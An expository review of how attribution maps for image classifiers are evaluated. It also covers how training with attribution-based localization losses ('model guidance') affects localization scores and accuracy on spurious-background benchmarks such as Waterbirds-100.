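All the scores for standard networks were low in absolute terms. A B-cos ResNet-50 reached 0.314, and BagNet-33, which classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, reached 0.797. Part of BagNet's lead may come from the test, which deletes one patch at a time and so treats patches as if they contributed independently. This is nearly true of BagNet but much less true of a network that combines distant parts of an image.

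### The same network with a different head

These rankings all take the trained network as given. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze the convolutional layers and trained only a new classification head, in two ways. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between class scores. If an image scores 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", adding 10 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged, but an attribution map for "cat" now explains a score of 15, of which 10 was added to both classes. Gairola and colleagues built two heads that give identical probabilities for every image, and the LRP maps for these heads scored 65.7% and 11.9% on GridPG.

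Binary cross-entropy is computed separately for each class score, so training penalizes adding the same amount to all of them. Switching to this loss raised the GridPG score of LRP from 52% to 92% on a ResNet-50 pre-trained without labels using DINO. The score rose by 18 to 32 percentage points on three other pre-trained networks. IxG and Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks.

Changing one layer can thus affect a method's score more than most switches between methods, and a ranking from one trained network may not hold for another with the same architecture. However, the low score of 11.9% may not reflect a flaw in LRP. The two heads produce the same probabilities but different raw class scores, and the map explains a raw score. Users who want to know why the network scored "cat" above "dog" need a map of the difference between the two scores, and cross-entropy training does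 not guarantee that the map for "cat" is close to that map.

### Vision transformers

Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left transformers to later work. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. In the original design, every layer passes information between all patches. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformer variants, using the same 1,000 images throughout. Their measures included whether the highest point of the map lies inside the object's bounding box and what share of the attribution falls inside the object's exact outline.

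| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest point in box: Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Highest point in box: IxG | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Share inside outline: Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Share inside outline: IxG | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The box measure inflates every method's score because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. By the stricter measure, no method put more than 60% of its attribution on the object in any network. Rankings by the box measure were only weakly correlated between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35.

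The design favours Grad-CAM over IxG because Nishankar and colleagues ran Grad-CAM near the end of each network and IxG at the pixels, which is the kind of comparison ML-Att was meant to replace. That advantage cannot explain why Grad-CAM's performance dropped sharply on EfficientViT. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the drop to a form of attention that spreads information over the whole image, so that a cell in the final feature maps no longer represents the image patch at the same position. If they are right, the good final-layer results in seven convolutional networks depended on a match between cells and patches that some newer networks lack.

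The other side of the trade-off reappears in transformers. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) describe in *DAVE* how cutting the image into patches leaves grid-like patterns in pixel-level maps, so many researchers settle for one value per patch. Their method computes maps for slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image, realigns the maps, and averages them. This tends to remove patterns tied to the grid and keep those tied to the object. Gaussian smoothing has the same aim, but DAVE averages over many versions of the input, which takes many passes through the network.

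### Whether a good score helps anyone find a fault

People use attribution maps largely to find out what is wrong with a classifier, but a localization score does not measure how well the maps help with this. If a classifier recognizes waterbirds by the water, a map that correctly marks the water and a map that wrongly marks the bird would both get a perfect GridPG score, because the bird and the water are in the same tile. GridPG also uses only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, so it includes few of the doubtful cases and mistakes that people want explained.

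Rao and colleagues concede that low GridPG scores may reflect the network's real behaviour and that DiFull cannot check attribution within a tile. They also write that input-layer maps are often "not very helpful to end users". This is plausible for maps that look like noise, but they ran no study with users. *Playing the Network Backward* likewise leaves open whether better scores lead to better results in practical tasks.

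Localization scores can still rule methods out, because a map that scatters its attribution almost evenly over four unrelated photographs won't help anyone find a fault in the classifier. To show that a map does help, researchers would have to plant a known fault in a classifier and compare how often people find it with and without the map. Neither the work by Rao and colleagues nor the later benchmarks included such an experiment.

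## Training classifiers with their own attribution maps

A training procedure can also use attribution maps to correct a classifier, without anyone looking at the maps. If the map for "bicycle" falls on the rider, the procedure can adjust the network's weights until the map falls on the bicycle. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized networks for large input gradients in regions that experts had marked as irrelevant. The networks then performed much better on test data that differed from the training data. Later researchers tried other penalties and attribution methods, but mostly on simple or synthetic images and under differing conditions, so it was unclear which choices worked best. In their 2023 paper, Rao and colleagues compared these choices on ordinary photographs. They call this kind of training "model guidance".

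Guidance adds a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = classification loss + λ × localization loss

The classification loss falls as the network's answers improve. The localization loss falls as the map for a class moves into the region that people marked for it. The number λ sets the weight of the localization loss. Rao and colleagues used bounding boxes for the marked regions, which people can draw much faster than exact outlines, although a box usually includes some background.

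Training follows the gradient of the total loss, so the attribution map must be differentiable. RISE, which uses random masks, does not produce differentiable maps. IntGrad does, but it is normally slow. The researchers therefore paired IntGrad with an X-DNN, a version of ResNet-50 without bias terms, which yields the exact IntGrad map in a single backward pass. They used IxG for an ordinary ResNet-50 and the built-in maps for a B-cos ResNet-50. To save more time, they penalized the map for only one class per image, chosen at random from the classes present.

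### Four localization losses

Rao and colleagues took three localization losses from earlier work and added a fourth, the Energy loss. For the first three, they first scaled the map so that its largest value was 1.

- **Energy** is minus the EPG score, the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- **L1** is the average difference, ignoring sign, between the map and a mask that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside.
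- **PPCE** (per-pixel cross-entropy) is minus the average logarithm of the map's values inside the box.
- **RRR\*** is the sum of the squared attributions outside the box. It generalizes the penalty of Ross and colleagues to any attribution method.

Suppose an image has four pixels. The box covers two of them, one filled by the object and the other by background. The table lists the losses for three possible maps.

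| Object | Background in box | Two pixels outside | Energy | L1 | PPCE | RRR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0.25 | infinite | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The map in the top row marks only the object. Energy and RRR* are already at their minimum for this map, but L1 and PPCE can still fall if the map also fills the background inside the box. PPCE is no higher for a map that covers the whole image, so it does not discourage attribution outside the box. RRR* does not reward attribution inside the box, and a map with only negative attribution on the object would also have a loss of 0. Energy depends on attribution both inside and outside the box but counts only positive values, so it does not penalize a patch of background that lowers the class score.

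### Results on VOC and COCO

Rao and colleagues tested the losses on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two photo collections in which one image can contain several classes. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, first for classification alone and then with the penalty, using three values of λ. They measured classification with the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that the network finds. For localization they used EPG and intersection over union (IoU). To compute IoU, they applied a threshold to the map to get a highlighted area, then divided its overlap with the box by the total area the two cover. Since better localization can lower accuracy, they kept every network for which no other was at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one, instead of picking one winner per setting.

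With few exceptions, Energy gave the best EPG scores and L1 the best IoU on both collections. Each loss did best on the measure it resembles. In the four-pixel example, the map that marks only the object has an IoU of 0.5 and the map that fills the box has an IoU of 1, so IoU favors maps that fill the box, as L1 does. In a more informative comparison, the researchers used exact object outlines, which exist for part of the VOC test set, to measure how much of the attribution inside the box fell on the object itself. Energy beat L1 for every network and layer. This result is less circular than the EPG scores because none of the losses used the outlines.

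At the input layer, the B-cos network's best EPG score on VOC was 71.7%, with an F1 score of 79.4%. The X-DNN reached 62.3% with an F1 of 68.9%, and the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 55.8% with an F1 of 69.0%. The B-cos network also had the best maps before guidance, and the pixel-level maps of the other two were still noisy after it. At the final layer, guidance improved localization in all three networks.

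Guidance needs few annotations. Boxes on only 25 VOC images, 1% of the training set, raised EPG by up to 23.0 percentage points while lowering F1 by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. With Energy, the boxes can also be inaccurate. When the researchers enlarged them by as much as 50% during training, networks trained with Energy kept nearly the same scores, while those trained with L1 got steadily worse. This fits the definitions, because L1 pushes attribution to fill the whole box, including the added background, whereas Energy only allows attribution there.

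Accuracy usually fell slightly as localization rose, with exceptions such as an X-DNN that gained 7.2 points of EPG and 1.4 points of F1. The decline makes sense because the test photographs resemble the training ones, so a rider is still a good clue that a bicycle is present, and guidance discourages the network from using that clue.

### A better map or a better network

Training with the Energy loss optimizes EPG, so a higher EPG score afterward does not show that the network uses different evidence. A network could minimize the loss and still depend on the background. Suppose the score for "waterbird" equals the strength of some bird feature if the background is water, and zero if it is land, with a sharp switch between the two. A small change to a background pixel does not flip the switch, so the gradient there is zero and IxG puts all the attribution on the bird. EPG is then perfect,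 yet replacing the water with land would reduce the score to zero. B-cos maps do not rule this out either. The matrix behind them depends on the whole image, so the background can still affect how much weight the bird's pixels get.

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that a network's maps don't always match its behaviour. In one experiment, a network had to tell images with one cross from images with two. During training, the position of a small marker in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer, but in the test images it indicated the wrong one. An ordinary network learned to rely on the marker and failed completely on the test images. Two gradient penalties, including the one from Ross and colleagues, stopped the maps from highlighting the marker and the network from relying on it, although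 training was unstable. But a network trained on images with scrambled pixels outside the regions marked as relevant also generalized, even though its maps still highlighted the marker.

Viviano and colleagues then trained networks on medical images in which the disease was correlated with the hospital or the camera view. Guidance helped when that correlation changed in the test data. However, they found no strong correspondence between how well a network's maps matched the experts' regions and how well the network performed, so the maps are a poor gauge of whether guidance has worked.

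In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) checked what networks had learned without using attribution maps. They trained networks to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round heads, and then tested them on plain triangles and circles. With 500 training images, networks trained with a gradient penalty got 79.5% right, compared with 76.4% for networks trained on labels alone. With 1,000 images, the gradient penalty did worse, at 82.2% compared with 84.6%. Tao and Shokri suspect that the two parts of the loss pull the weights in conflicting directions. Their method instead alternates between training the network on the labels and training an added layer to make the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region alone. Networks trained this way got 89.0% right with 500 images and 91.6% with 1,000. The drawings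 are very simple and the experiment did not include the Energy loss, but the test is good because a network can't pass it by changing its map.

*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the objection differently, by keeping the map out of the loss. The researchers added a small gate to a ResNet-50 that assigns each location in the final feature maps a number between 0 and 1. They trained these numbers to match the box, and the network multiplied its features by them before classifying the image. They then computed Grad-CAM on the features from before the gate. On photographs of 200 bird species, a score for how well the highlighted area matches the true box rose from 0.584 to 0.715, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. Penalizing the map directly raised the score further, to 0.769, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

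When Liang and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and trained only the gate and the classification head, the score reached just 0.597, so most of the improvement came from changes in the features the network computes. This answers part of the objection, since boxes can evidently change more than the map, but it does not establish which evidence the network uses to answer.

### Birds on the wrong background

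Accuracy on images with a misleading background is a more independent test, because the localization loss does not include it. The Waterbirds-100 dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. In the training set, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a network can classify every training image correctly from the background alone. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

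Rao and colleagues guided networks with boxes on a random 1% of the training images. They removed the mismatched combinations from the validation set so that they could not tune the training to the test conditions. Each guided result is the average of four runs (two random seeds, each with two different sets of annotated images), and each unguided result is the average of two. The table shows accuracy in percent for the Energy loss, with the spread between runs.

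| Network | Guided layer | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | none | 37.2 ± 0.2 | 43.4 ± 2.4 | 68.7 ± 0.2 |
| B-cos | input | 40.4 ± 1.0 | 56.1 ± 4.0 | 71.2 ± 0.1 |
| B-cos | final | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 53.1 ± 0.8 | 71.1 ± 0.9 |
| X-DNN | none | 39.8 ± 0.7 | 38.6 ± 2.5 | 69.1 ± 0.6 |
| X-DNN | input | 47.0 ± 9.1 | 49.2 ± 4.8 | 73.1 ± 3.4 |
| X-DNN | final | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 54.2 ± 3.2 | 71.9 ± 4.2 |
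| Ordinary ResNet-50 | none | 39.6 ± 0.7 | 53.7 ± 2.1 | 70.8 ± 0.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | input | 42.4 ± 2.6 | 47.9 ± 3.5 | 71.2 ± 1.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | final | 56.1 ± 7.0 | 60.7 ± 5.5 | 78.1 ± 2.6 |

The paper's main text gives only B-cos results. It calls waterbirds on land the "worst group" and reports that accuracy for them rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. But accuracy was lower for landbirds on water, where it rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, and it means the guided network's answer in this group still matched the background more often than the bird.

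The ordinary ResNet-50 guided at the final layer had the largest overall gain, from 70.8% to 78.1%, and was the only network in the table to exceed 50% in both mismatched groups. Guiding the same network at the input layer lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 53.7% to 47.9%, perhaps because the noisy pixel-level maps at that layer are a poor training signal. With so few runs and spreads of up to 10 points, small differences between rows mean little, but the gain of 16.5 points on landbirds on water is less likely to be due to chance. The B-cos network, which had the best EPG scores on VOC, gained only about 2.5 points overall here.

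Rao and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, which addresses the objection more directly. They guided networks towards the area outside the box and scored them on naming the background. The training images and labels were the same as before, because birds and backgrounds always match in the training set, so only the penalty differed. Without guidance, the B-cos network's answer agreed with the bird for 43.4% of waterbirds on land. Guidance towards the bird raised that share to 56.1%, and guidance towards the background lowered it to 37.2%. A penalty that altered only the map could not have moved the answers in both directions. The ordinary ResNet-50 responded less reliably. Guiding its input layer towards the background lowered its overall accuracy at naming the background from 78.1% to 75.1%.

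### Later guidance methods

In the sharp-switch example, the gradient is zero at the image itself but large at the point where the background flips the answer. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) designed a penalty that can catch some such cases. It uses the largest gradient at the irrelevant pixels anywhere in a neighbourhood of the image. Finding the exact maximum takes too long, so they approximated it, for instance by trying random changes to those pixels. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy in the worst group was 51.7% without guidance, 63.0% with the penalty from Ross and colleagues, and 78.2% with the random version of the new penalty. They report that annotating 20% of the training images can be enough.

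Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, replaced bounding boxes with yes-or-no answers. They showed people each training image with its Grad-CAM highlight and asked whether the highlight was mainly on the bird. If people answered yes, training kept the new map close to the old one, and if they answered no, it moved the map elsewhere. The study used the original Waterbirds dataset, in which about 5% of the training birds are on the wrong background, so its figures are not comparable with those for Waterbirds-100. Accuracy in the worst group was 72.3%, or 76.0% when the researchers also removed neurons that people had judged irrelevant, compared with 66.4% for guidance with bounding boxes, following the 2023 paper. Average accuracy across the groups was about 85% to 86% for all three methods.

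The gap was much wider for a smile classifier that had learned to rely on hair colour. The yes-no method raised accuracy in the worst group from 32.6% to 83.3%, while boxes left it at 33.3%. Lee and colleagues blame the shape of the boxes. A rectangle around the eyes and mouth also contains the nose and cheeks, where hair often appears, and the loss does not discourage the classifier from using anything inside the box. They ran the box method themselves, and its developers might have got better results, but probably not by enough to close the 50-point gap.

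*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025), which Schiele co-authored, used no annotations beyond the class labels. Its network learns masks that switch off locations in its feature maps. On Waterbirds-100, training gradually reduced the share of active locations to 25% or 35%, and accuracy in the worst group rose from 39.6% to 78.1% for a ConvNeXt-tiny network. The background predicts the training labels just as well as the bird does, so it is not obvious why the masks should keep the bird. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network that must switch off most locations will keep the features that generalize best.

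They compare their result with 56.1% for the guided B-cos network, but that figure is for waterbirds on land, and the network's accuracy on landbirds on water was 40.4%. The type of network also makes a large difference. With a ResNet-50, the better of the two AIM versions reached 52.2% (± 9.1) in the worst group and 73.8% overall. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Rao and colleagues guided at the final layer, with boxes on 1% of the images, did slightly better, at 56.1% in the worst group and 78.1% overall.

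In one of the AIM results, accuracy improved without a better localization score. One version of ConvNeXt-tiny reached 77.1% accuracy in the worst group, nearly double the original figure, while its average EPG score stayed at 57.2%.
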